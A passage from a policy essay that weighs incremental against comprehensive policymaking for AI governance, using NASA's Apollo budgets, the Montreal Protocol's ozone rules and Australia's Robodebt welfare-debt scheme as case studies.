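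The decline was easy to see, because Congress passes a budget every year, but it came in modest steps. Spending fell by 9, 13, 10, 12 and 10 per cent in the five years to 1971, or 43 per cent in all. By the time Nixon's committee heard the Mars plan, spending had fallen by more than a quarter and NASA had stopped production of the Saturn V, the only rocket that could carry astronauts to the Moon. Reversing the decline would have meant restarting factories and rehiring people as well as restoring the money. The United States therefore dismantled incrementally a programme it had begun with one bold decision, and it considered the whole question openly only when much of the capacity had gone.

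### Dror, Etzioni and Lustick

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small changes are enough only when present policies already give broadly satisfactory results, and when the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same from year to year. A highways department that widens one junction at a time meets these conditions, but a government facing a new problem does not, because it can learn little from its past steps about what to do next. Dror feared that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for inertia.

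In *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, Dror (1969) later argued that an improvement must reach a critical size before it affects policymaking as a whole, because other parts of the system neutralise anything smaller. For instance, officials may turn a new planning method into an empty ritual. He also thought some improvements could do harm, such as making a government more efficient at carrying out its orders, because inefficiency protects the public by slowing down foolish decisions. A ministry that uses AI to act faster on its decisions would run the same risk.

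In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni tried to combine the two methods in an approach he called mixed scanning. He explained it with weather satellites. Photographing the entire sky in detail would produce more pictures than anyone could study, so he suggested using two cameras, one to cover the whole sky roughly and another to photograph in detail the places where the first had shown something unusual. Governments could likewise make a few fundamental decisions after a broad survey, then work out the details in small steps.

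Etzioni regarded Congress's creation of NASA in 1958 and its backing of Kennedy's goal in 1961 as fundamental decisions. The yearly budget increases that followed looked incremental, but they carried out a commitment Congress had already made. The missions also went step by step. Apollo 8 circled the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 10 flew the lander close to the surface the following May without touching down, before Apollo 11 attempted a landing. On this reading, Apollo shows that governments sometimes have to commit to a whole goal at the start, but not that they have to achieve it all at once. Etzioni thought small steps without an earlier fundamental decision amount to drifting, which is close to what Congress said about the shuttle programme in 2003.

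Ian Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, made a more limited criticism. Disjointed incrementalism is Lindblom's name for small-step analysis that many separate groups carry out with no one in charge. Organisation theorists had recommended it as a rational response to complicated problems, but Lustick argued that certain conditions reduce its "relative utility". Because the utility is relative, small steps may work badly in some setting and still work better than a grand plan. According to Pal's summary, Lustick also pointed out that incrementalism is less likely where one set of actors has disproportionate control over decisions.

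### Replies to the critics

In 1992 Andrew Weiss and Edward Woodhouse listed four standard criticisms of incrementalism: that it has no goals, favours the status quo, suits only a narrow range of problems and discourages analysis. They questioned all four. Lindblom had already answered the charge about analysis by distinguishing small policy steps from small studies. The charge about range is harder to dismiss, but a critic who makes it still has to explain how else a government should handle a problem that nobody understands. Weiss and Woodhouse were also disappointed in incrementalism's supporters, who had never made a sustained attempt to explain how officials could get better at it.

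Another reply is that it may be impossible to tell a small step from a large one. The mathematician Michael Dempster and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1979 that there is "no magic size for an increment". They cared more about whether officials were still following a regular pattern, and looked for the "shift points" at which it broke. NASA's budget shows why a fixed threshold would not help. The 17 per cent rise in 1966 was the last stage of an extraordinary commitment, while the 9 per cent cut the next year began the retreat. An analyst who counted only changes above, say, 15 per cent as important would have noticed the rise and missed the turning point.

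Year-by-year patterns can also hide longer movements. Wildavsky and his colleagues had shown that simple rules could predict how much of an agency's request Congress would grant. But Bassein and Schulman point out that those rules predicted growth over several years poorly, and that one analyst had obtained equally close fits from random numbers. They proposed that agencies grow in surges, with quiet periods while staff sort out who does what. They looked for these waves in spending from 1945 to 1981 across 17 policy areas, 37 departments and agencies and 15 individual programmes, but their estimates of how long the waves lasted were unreliable. Still, they had a good theoretical reason to expect surges. A lobby that accepts a small gain every year may teach everyone to expect small gains, which locks its programme in at a low level. It might do better to save its strength and press hard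 at intervals.

Undoing a step is often harder than taking it, even when both are small. Dempster and Wildavsky (1980), in *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process*, found that federal spending falls in lean periods by much less than it rose beforehand, so each cycle starts from a higher base. Agencies treated the spending ceilings they received from the budget office as minimum guarantees, which made any later cut painful. NASA was an exception. Its spending did fall, and it lost the capacity that would have been hardest to replace. In both cases, the size of a step gives little indication of how easily a government can reverse it.

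Incrementalists can fairly question how well bold intervention works. Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* objects that reformers who demand it often have no evidence for it. A review in Australian Book Review of *Gradual*, a book defending incremental change, says that President Johnson's Great Society programmes for poor children stalled in the 1960s because the government made big changes quickly, with too little time to build support or test its assumptions. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance that draws on Lindblom, cites India's Five-Year Plans as an example of how far results can depart from a plan's design. Apollo is an unusually favourable case for bold intervention because its engineers could predict where the Moon would be, and nothing they did would change that.

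Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, gives the fullest assessment of Lindblom's theory, and it is mixed. He thinks Lindblom's attack on the comprehensive method has held up well, because the evidence that people have limited powers of reasoning and conflicting preferences is stronger than it was in 1959. Incrementalism has almost disappeared as a complete strategy for making policy, but its main ingredients are thriving in computer science and operations research, where people search near an existing solution, adjust it repeatedly and have many minds work on the same problem. They often combine these techniques with a calculation of the best option, which Lindblom associated with the comprehensive method.

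A computer can try a million small changes and discard the bad ones with almost no harm done, but when a government tries a small change on a million people, they bear the consequences. Bendor's evidence therefore supports Lindblom's techniques most strongly where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. The argument about gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt that this condition holds for AI.

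Limited knowledge doesn't always make politicians cautious. Pal observes that leaders who understand a problem poorly but want to look decisive may take a large gamble, especially if few institutions can restrain them. A government alarmed about AI could overreact as easily as it could move in small steps. It might adopt a badly designed ban or a badly designed plan to automate everything before a rival does.

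### Building something and preventing something

Apollo tried to create a capacity that did not exist, whereas most proposals to protect human influence would keep something people already have. This changes where the threshold lies. A ministry that still employs a thousand caseworkers can keep all of them, or half, or fifty, and each can go on deciding claims. If it has dismissed them all, it has to find people who remember the job, have them train others, and rebuild offices and procedures before anyone can decide a claim. Protecting human work is therefore divisible while the workers remain, but may become indivisible after they leave. The threshold also shifted for NASA. It needed an enormous effort to create its moon rockets, but a modest one would then have kept a few in production. Once the factories closed, it needed an enormous effort again.

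Support would also have to last longer. Kennedy gave NASA a deadline, and the public could watch it succeed on television. A successful limit on AI would produce no comparable event. People would notice the products they had gone without, but not the loss of control that the limit had prevented. If Schulman is right that support for an indivisible policy decays after its peak, a limit that had to last for generations would be harder to sustain than Apollo, which had to last eight years. It might take much less effort, though. Hundreds of thousands of people had to do their jobs well for Apollo to work, while a limit on the most powerful AI models would mainly require a few companies to refrain from exceeding it.

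The number of actors matters because a rival can cancel the effect of a limit that one actor adopts. The Soviet Union could have spoiled Apollo's triumph by landing first, but it could not have stopped American rockets from working. Suppose a country has five benefit offices, each serving the same number of claimants in its own district, and one keeps human caseworkers while the others switch to AI. A fifth of claimants still have a person deciding their claims. Now suppose five delivery companies compete for the same customers, and only one keeps human drivers, at a higher price. Its customers can switch to the cheaper companies, and eventually human drivers may deliver no parcels.

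The important distinction is thus between places where people can take their business elsewhere and places where they can't. Most measures fall somewhere between the two:

| Measure | What one government gains by acting alone | What could cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials decide benefit claims | Claimants deal with someone who can overrule the machine | Officials come to approve whatever the machine recommends |
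| Soldiers must carry out certain orders in person | A coup at home becomes harder | Rival armies automate and grow stronger |
| A tax on AI profits pays for human work | Revenue and jobs while the companies stay | Companies move abroad |
| A cap on the power of AI models | A delay, if its own companies lead | Developers elsewhere carry on |

Even the cap has a little value when one country adopts it alone. If that country's developers are six months ahead of everyone else and stop, the cap can delay more powerful AI by up to six months, whereas a rocket that runs out of fuel provides no such partial benefit. But the country loses its lead, and the cap has no further effect after six months. A permanent cap would need to cover every developer capable of exceeding it. That might mean a handful of companies today and many more once powerful models become cheaper to train, so the number of developers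 an agreement had to cover would grow while governments were negotiating. Several of the bans and pauses now under discussion face this difficulty.

Keeping human caseworkers is only partly a divisible measure. Claimants at one office benefit whatever the other offices do, and the office keeps skills that the others might later want to borrow. It can also adopt what *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* calls mandatory inefficiency, which includes deliberately slow decision-making and a protected budget for prevention, without losing claimants to a foreign competitor. But Kulveit and colleagues also want the state to go on needing people, and one office full of caseworkers does little for that. If they went on strike, the government could send their claims to an automated office. Fair treatment and skills increase in proportion to the number of offices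 that keep their caseworkers, while bargaining power may appear only when enough offices do so.

Some researchers doubt that loss of control over AI has a single threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, on a scale that runs from harm people can easily contain, through severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, to permanent loss. If this is right, a partial measure can be worth adopting because it keeps the damage repairable. The last category does have a threshold, though, since a permanent loss leaves no second chance.

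### How far the critics' conditions apply

Dror's conditions for muddling through give a more exact test than the comparison with Apollo. He required present policies to be broadly satisfactory, and the encouraging early years that Duvenaud expects would seem to meet that requirement. This is awkward for Dror as well as Lindblom, because officials who used the requirement to judge when muddling through is safe would be misled.

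His requirement that the problem stay the same is more plainly unmet, because the early replacements of clerks are such a poor guide to the later ones. Changes in AI itself might also make last year's evidence obsolete. But one part of the problem, whether a claimant can get a person to reconsider a decision, stays much the same each year, and officials can improve it by trial and error.

A state's policy tools would change too, because familiar ones such as taxes on wages depend on human work. AI might supply new tools, such as faster audits, but a state that relied on AI companies for them would be less free to use them against those companies.

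Lustick's point about disproportionate control applies only partly at present. AI companies are rich, but they compete with one another, and legislatures, courts, unions and newspapers can still hinder them. His condition would hold if a few firms or one government controlled the systems that everyone else depended on. A comprehensive plan would be no safer then, since whoever dominated incremental bargaining would also dominate the drafting. Governments therefore have a reason to act before power becomes that unequal, whichever method they prefer.

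Governments should choose between the methods measure by measure, according to what Lustick calls relative utility. Where one government can gain something alone and correct the measure later, as with keeping people in charge of decisions in its own offices, an untested national design has little advantage over small steps. Where rivals can cancel the gain, small national steps may achieve very little, and governments need some commitment that covers enough of the others. Pal similarly argues that the G20 countries called summits in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, because a series of separate national adjustments could not deal with a global panic.

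Such a commitment can be built in stages. Robert Letzler's *Strategic Incrementalism* (2017) considers how reformers can work towards a comprehensive goal, such as a carbon policy that covers the whole economy, through smaller changes when politics rules out doing everything at once. Each change has to attract enough supporters to pass, and reformers should also choose it for its effect on later ones. The danger is the lock-in that Bassein and Schulman describe, in which everyone comes to see the small step as the limit of what is possible. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives related advice for AI policy. It recommends that governments include ways to revise and withdraw a rule from the start, but warns that early rules can set a course that is hard to correct with later ones. A weak agreement among a few countries could attract others until it covered nearly everyone, or it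 could lead countries to believe they had already done enough.

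## The ozone treaties, where small steps reversed a cumulative harm

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are as good an example as defenders of incremental policy have of small steps dealing with a harm that builds up over decades. The first treaty set no limits, and governments might have gone no further. The second would have let the damage keep growing. Yet within seven years governments had tightened the rules enough to reverse it, and every country eventually joined.

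Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies began to sell around 1930 for refrigerators, and later for spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning electronics. They seemed ideal because they don't burn or poison people, and they react with few other substances. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. No single can of deodorant released enough CFCs to do noticeable harm, but the gases accumulated as people kept using them.

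The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, while the European Community capped its capacity to make them. When treaty talks began, each side proposed that everyone adopt the policy it already had. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research, monitoring and information sharing, but not to cuts.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. The survey had measured it from the ground since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had marked them as probable errors. The discovery of this "ozone hole" put pressure on the negotiators, who adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They tightened it in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The main obligations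 for developed countries were:

| Agreement | CFCs in the 1987 protocol, compared with 1986 | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limit | No limit |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | End halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
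| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, 100% by 1996 | End halons by 1994, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996, and HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, by 2030 |

Developing countries received an extra ten years to meet the original limits, and later agreements also gave them more time.

### Why cutting emissions by half was not enough

A stock is the amount of something that has built up, and a flow is the amount that enters or leaves in a given period. Suppose the air holds 100 units of a gas, loses 1 unit a year through natural processes and gains 4 from factories. The stock grows by 3 units a year. If governments halve emissions, it still grows by 1 unit a year. Emissions must fall by 75 per cent, to 1 unit a year, for the stock to stop growing.

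The longer-term result depends on how the gas breaks down. If the air removes 1 per cent of whatever it holds each year, rather than a fixed 1 unit, the figures are:

| Cut in emissions | Change in the first year | Stock after 20 years | Level the stock eventually approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 155 | 400 |
| 50% | +1 | 118 | 200 |
| 75% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | −1 | 82 | 0 |

A government could halve its emissions and truthfully announce a large reduction while the amount of gas in the atmosphere was on its way to doubling. Even 69 years after a total ban, half the original gas would remain.

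These invented numbers are close to the real ones. One of the main CFCs lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere and another about 50. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that emissions would have to fall by about 85 per cent to stop concentrations from rising. The Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut from only some countries and did not cover several other chlorine compounds. The treaty's scientific advisers later calculated that the London terms would also have failed to bring a lasting decline. Copenhagen was the first agreement strong enough to bring one.

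A problem like this would easily mislead Lindblom's administrator, who compares this year with last. He would see emissions fall after 1987 and conclude that the policy was working. He would discover that it was failing only if he measured the concentration of the chemicals in the air and calculated the level it was heading for.

### What made the later steps possible

In August and September 1987, researchers flew aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole and found ozone falling where a reactive form of chlorine was rising. They announced the results two weeks after diplomats had adopted the protocol. In March 1988 an international panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would stop making them.

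The negotiators had already arranged for such findings to reach governments. The protocol required expert assessments in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter, so nobody had to argue for each new review. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, published a timetable for the latest assessment, with second drafts due in January 2026, outside review in April and a meeting of the reviewers in Geneva in July. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring with a key role in the treaty's later changes.

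An unusual legal rule let members tighten the protocol's limits quickly. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, which can take years. The protocol kept that procedure for adding new chemicals, but members could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed through an "adjustment." If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption could decide. The new limit would bind every member six months after formal notice. In practice, members have agreed by consensus. A country was therefore bound by the tighter limit even if its legislature did nothing, whereas inaction on the American minimum wage lets that protection weaken.

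In the previous section, a delivery company's restraint could be cancelled out by rivals taking its customers. CFC makers could have undermined the protocol in a similar way by moving to countries outside it, so the protocol banned imports of the listed chemicals from non-members and later restricted products containing them. It also took effect only once countries representing at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers. Poorer countries wanted help paying for the switch, and in London the members created a fund to provide it. China and India joined soon afterwards. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's next three years, more than half of it new money.

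Industry also needed substitutes to sell. Chemical companies developed HCFCs and then chlorine-free HFCs, and a worldwide ban on CFCs guaranteed buyers for these more expensive products. Some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water, or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. CFCs had been in use for half a century by 1987, so we would expect from Collingridge's dilemma that they would be very hard to remove. Substitutes made removing them much easier because people could keep their refrigerators.

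A clumsier treaty might also have worked, because the expected benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the American government supported strong controls largely because it expected Americans to gain so much from them. An official analysis had put the costs at about $21 billion and the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at over $1 trillion even if no other country acted. But the balance was already favourable in 1985, when the talks produced no cuts, so it doesn't explain how a 50 per cent cut became a total ban so quickly. The treaty's reviews and adjustments explain that better.

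### A slow recovery with some leaks

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Some uses remain. In July 2026, for example, delegates were still discussing a halon used in civil aviation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The ozone layer itself will take much longer to recover. The 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, reports that the Antarctic hole is expected to recover somewhat later, in the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's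 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery and to the treaty's success, because winds also affect it. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, though the amount of ozone-damaging chemicals in the air had barely changed. NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and said that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with as much of those chemicals in the air as in 2000. The chemicals have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

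The members also exempted feedstocks, the CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that rising feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. The same exemption allows more pollution as industry uses more feedstock, which is policy drift within the best example of incremental success. Members considered the problem in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks.

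The substitutes also caused harm, because HFCs don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to reduce them, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission cites an estimate that the agreement will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The agreement fits Lindblom's view of policymaking, since it corrected an error that an earlier correction had caused. But the second correction took almost thirty years, during which the gases went on accumulating.

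Measurement remains essential because members' own reports can be wrong. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues showed that emissions of one CFC had risen since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. They could find the source because the stations happened to be downwind of it. Many regions have no station nearby. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed adding stations but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed an unexplained gap between reported emissions of one HFC and the amount scientists find in the air.

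### Learning by trial and error when an error could be disastrous

In *Averting Catastrophe*, published in 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse examined why the United States had so far escaped disaster from nuclear power, toxic chemicals, genetic engineering and threats to the ozone layer. They found that regulators had learned by trial and error, but with protections. The regulators took precautions against the worst possibilities first, tested for dangers before experience revealed them, watched for early signs of error, and put most effort into the most serious risks. Ordinary trial and error looks reckless for such technologies, since a single error might kill thousands of people and the harm might take decades to appear.

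Genetic engineering is their clearest case. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The American government's 1976 guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required others to take place in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria. Researchers then tested some of the feared outcomes. For example, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and found the result far less infectious than the virus itself. The government relaxed its rules as such evidence accumulated.

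The ozone negotiators started with weak rules and tightened them, while the biologists had done the opposite. Starting with strict rules is safer, because a mistaken rule then leads to delay instead of damage. But it is much easier before people depend on a technology, and in 1976 no household appliance relied on recombinant DNA.

Weak first steps worked for ozone partly by luck. Scientists had not predicted the Antarctic hole, and the harm from CFCs might have been much worse before anyone noticed it. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, noted that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had happened to build its products around bromine compounds, he thought, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons in the 1970s, before it knew enough to respond. The same caution applies to the record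 that Morone and Woodhouse studied, because a country can avoid catastrophe for decades through good regulation or luck, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

### Climate policy and steps that are hard to undo

Climate negotiators copied much of the ozone design. They began with a general convention in 1992, added a protocol with partial cuts in 1997 and now hold scheduled reviews. Scientists have also measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. Yet the amount keeps rising, because fossil fuels supply most of the economy's energy, substitutes were more expensive for a long time, and the agreements lack the ozone treaty's strong trade rules. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries also choose their own targets.

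The effort has done some good. A draft decision from the November 2026 climate talks, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), refers to projections of more than 4°C of warming made before the Paris Agreement, and about 2.6°C now if countries fully carry out their national plans. But Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries at the same talks failed to agree on a proposed "pact". Good measurements and regular meetings evidently don't produce large emissions cuts by themselves.

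Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld (2012) called climate change a "super wicked" problem. Time is running out, the people causing the problem are also the ones trying to solve it, no central authority is strong enough, and governments keep putting off action even when they know delay is harmful. Levin and her colleagues recommended small steps that are hard to undo and that gain support as they spread to more people, rather than one comprehensive agreement. A subsidy for solar panels, for instance, gives installers and homeowners a reason to defend it at the next election.

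This reverses one of Lindblom's reasons for small steps, that officials could easily correct them. Governments can reconcile the two ideas by keeping the technology easy to change and the protection hard to remove. They could still lock in a bad protection. The ozone treaty dealt with this danger by letting members exempt essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, without reopening the whole ban.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

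For AI, the stock would be all the work and decisions that people have handed over to machines, and the flow would be what they hand over each year. A law that halved new handovers might look like a success while the total kept growing. To hold the total level, people would have to take back as much as they handed over.

CFCs break down naturally once emissions stop, but no comparable process returns work to people. People may also find it harder to take work back as they lose the necessary skills. In the earlier example, if the air removed only half a unit of gas a year instead of 1, governments would have to cut emissions by 87.5 per cent, rather than 75 per cent, to keep the gas level steady. Similarly, a limit on delegation that was strong enough when a legislature passed it could become too weak as people lose skills.

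Measurement is the condition furthest from being met. Every molecule of a given CFC is identical, so one instrument can count them anywhere, but researchers are still working out what indicators of human influence should measure. Scheduled reviews would be easier. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio already publishes regular reports on AI safety, though no treaty obliges governments to respond to them. Adjustments without fresh ratification would first require a treaty, and so far such treaties have only been proposed.

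Trade rules look more promising, because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and countries in an agreement could refuse to sell them to countries outside it. A few developers also train the most capable models, much as a few firms made most CFCs. But an existing AI model can go on replacing people after its developer stops training new ones, whereas DuPont's customers eventually ran out of CFCs once it stopped making them.

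Good substitutes are harder to find for AI than for CFCs. The new refrigerants cooled food as well as the old ones, so consumers gave up little. The obvious substitute for an AI system that decides benefit claims is a person, but a ministry that uses such a system chose it because people were slower or more expensive. AI tools that help caseworkers without replacing them might be acceptable if they performed nearly as well as the automated system. Companies would need a reason to sell these tools, as the ban on CFCs gave chemical companies a reason to sell HFCs.

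The ozone negotiators also had the advantage of not depending on the substances they were regulating to do their own work. A diplomat could vote to ban CFCs without losing the ability to read the evidence, draft the ban or check whether others obeyed it. Governments negotiating limits on AI may rely on AI for all three tasks. The ozone treaty's members took a modest step toward such reliance at their November 2026 meeting, when they agreed to save resources by using software to translate meeting documents.

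## Australia's Robodebt scheme, where lost human judgment was noticed late and restored

Unlike the ozone negotiators, Australia's welfare administration already depended on the technology that was causing harm. It had handed part of its work to software, and the government took years to reverse this after people began to object to the results. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government used tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits, and demanded repayment. The scheme's central calculation was a simple division, far from modern AI, but the scheme removed human judgment from decisions that mattered a great deal to people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later established who had noticed this and what they did about it.

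### Dividing a year by 26

Australian law bases unemployment and similar benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses a job gets help at once. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread the income evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for 13 fortnights. (All amounts here are in Australian dollars, and the benefit rates in this example are invented.) She is entitled to $500 a fortnight while unemployed, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She reports her income correctly and receives $6,500. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of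 unemployment:

supposed overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

supposed debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

A 10 per cent penalty brings the total to $6,435, which is nearly everything she received, though she owes nothing. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who earns a steady $1,000 all year, so averaging was most likely to go wrong for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

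The scheme did give people a chance to correct the figures. But only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Some letters went to old addresses. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual income, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department now asked for evidence from as long as five years before.

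### The checks that staff used to make

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. Staff used to pick out the roughly 20,000 cases a year that looked most like overpayments and investigate them by hand. Robodebt changed that process in five ways:

| Before | Under Robodebt | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| A mismatch with tax data prompted an inquiry | A mismatch could establish a debt unless the person disproved it | The department already had the data |
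| Staff could require employers to supply pay details | People had to find their own payslips | Less work for staff |
| Staff averaged income in limited cases, often with the person's agreement | The system averaged income whenever it had no accepted alternative | Staff already knew the method |
| An officer examined the file and contacted the person | Most cases were meant to go through online without an officer | Fewer staff hours per debt |
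| Staff reviewed one year at a time | The system went back about five years | More recoveries from old records |

The changes did much more harm together than any would have alone. Average income is a harmless reason to open a file if an officer then rings the employer, but if nobody rings, the debt is calculated from the average. An analyst who studied each change separately, as incremental analysis encourages, could easily have missed this.

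The department wanted to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken staff 43 years at the old rate. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Staff had previously reviewed about that many cases a year.

In March 2015, the plan reached the Cabinet committee that reviews spending. The package that contained Robodebt was one of 51 social services proposals for the 2015 budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. The government expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new data-matching.

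The scheme should have required an Act of Parliament. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. A note to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the scheme would need legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging, claimed no legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

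A bill would have required Parliament to vote openly to change, years later, the basis on which people had received benefits, and the Royal Commission thought the public would certainly have objected. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him of corrupt conduct, but found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled the other department's officials. Because some of the people involved hid how large the change was, Robodebt is not a pure example of many honest people taking reasonable steps.

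### Five years of warnings

People objected at every stage, and most of them were right.

| When | Who raised the alarm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | The Cabinet proposal omitted their warning |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Her warnings went unheeded, and she retired in 2017 |
| December 2016 | The tax office, journalists and people with debt notices | Human Services paused the system in January, then resumed it |
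| From March 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal | The department kept averaging other people's income |
| Mid-2017 | A Senate committee | The government did not suspend the scheme as the committee advised |
| February 2019 | Victoria Legal Aid, in the Federal Court | The department cancelled the first client's debt, so the lawyers brought a second case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Two months later the government stopped raising debts on averages alone |
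| November 2019 | The Federal Court | The government agreed to orders that an averaged debt was invalid |

Taylor could see the problem because her job still involved looking at files, but she had no authority to stop it. She told her superiors that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed, and wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

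More senior people had some authority. Karen Harfield, a general manager, told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she knew the department was averaging more people's income than it had intended, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022). Paul McBride of Social Services, which had advised against the plan in 2014, learned in January 2017 that Human Services was using averaging unlawfully. He told the inquiry that stopping it was "not his responsibility," according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023).

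Lindblom expected every important interest to have a defender. Several official bodies were supposed to defend benefit recipients, including a tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Both looked at Robodebt in early 2017, but the scheme continued.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt, and others reached the same conclusion. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where the decision would have been public. It didn't, so it could keep losing cases while everyone who had not appealed kept paying.

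The Ombudsman examined the whole system but depended on officials for the facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. This was worse than having no review, because the government could cite an independent review to answer its critics.

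Journalists needed officials' cooperation less because people with false debts were telling their own stories. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism. He called this a response to public claims, but he had far more power than the recipients. Anyone who spoke to a newspaper risked having his office respond with details from their file.

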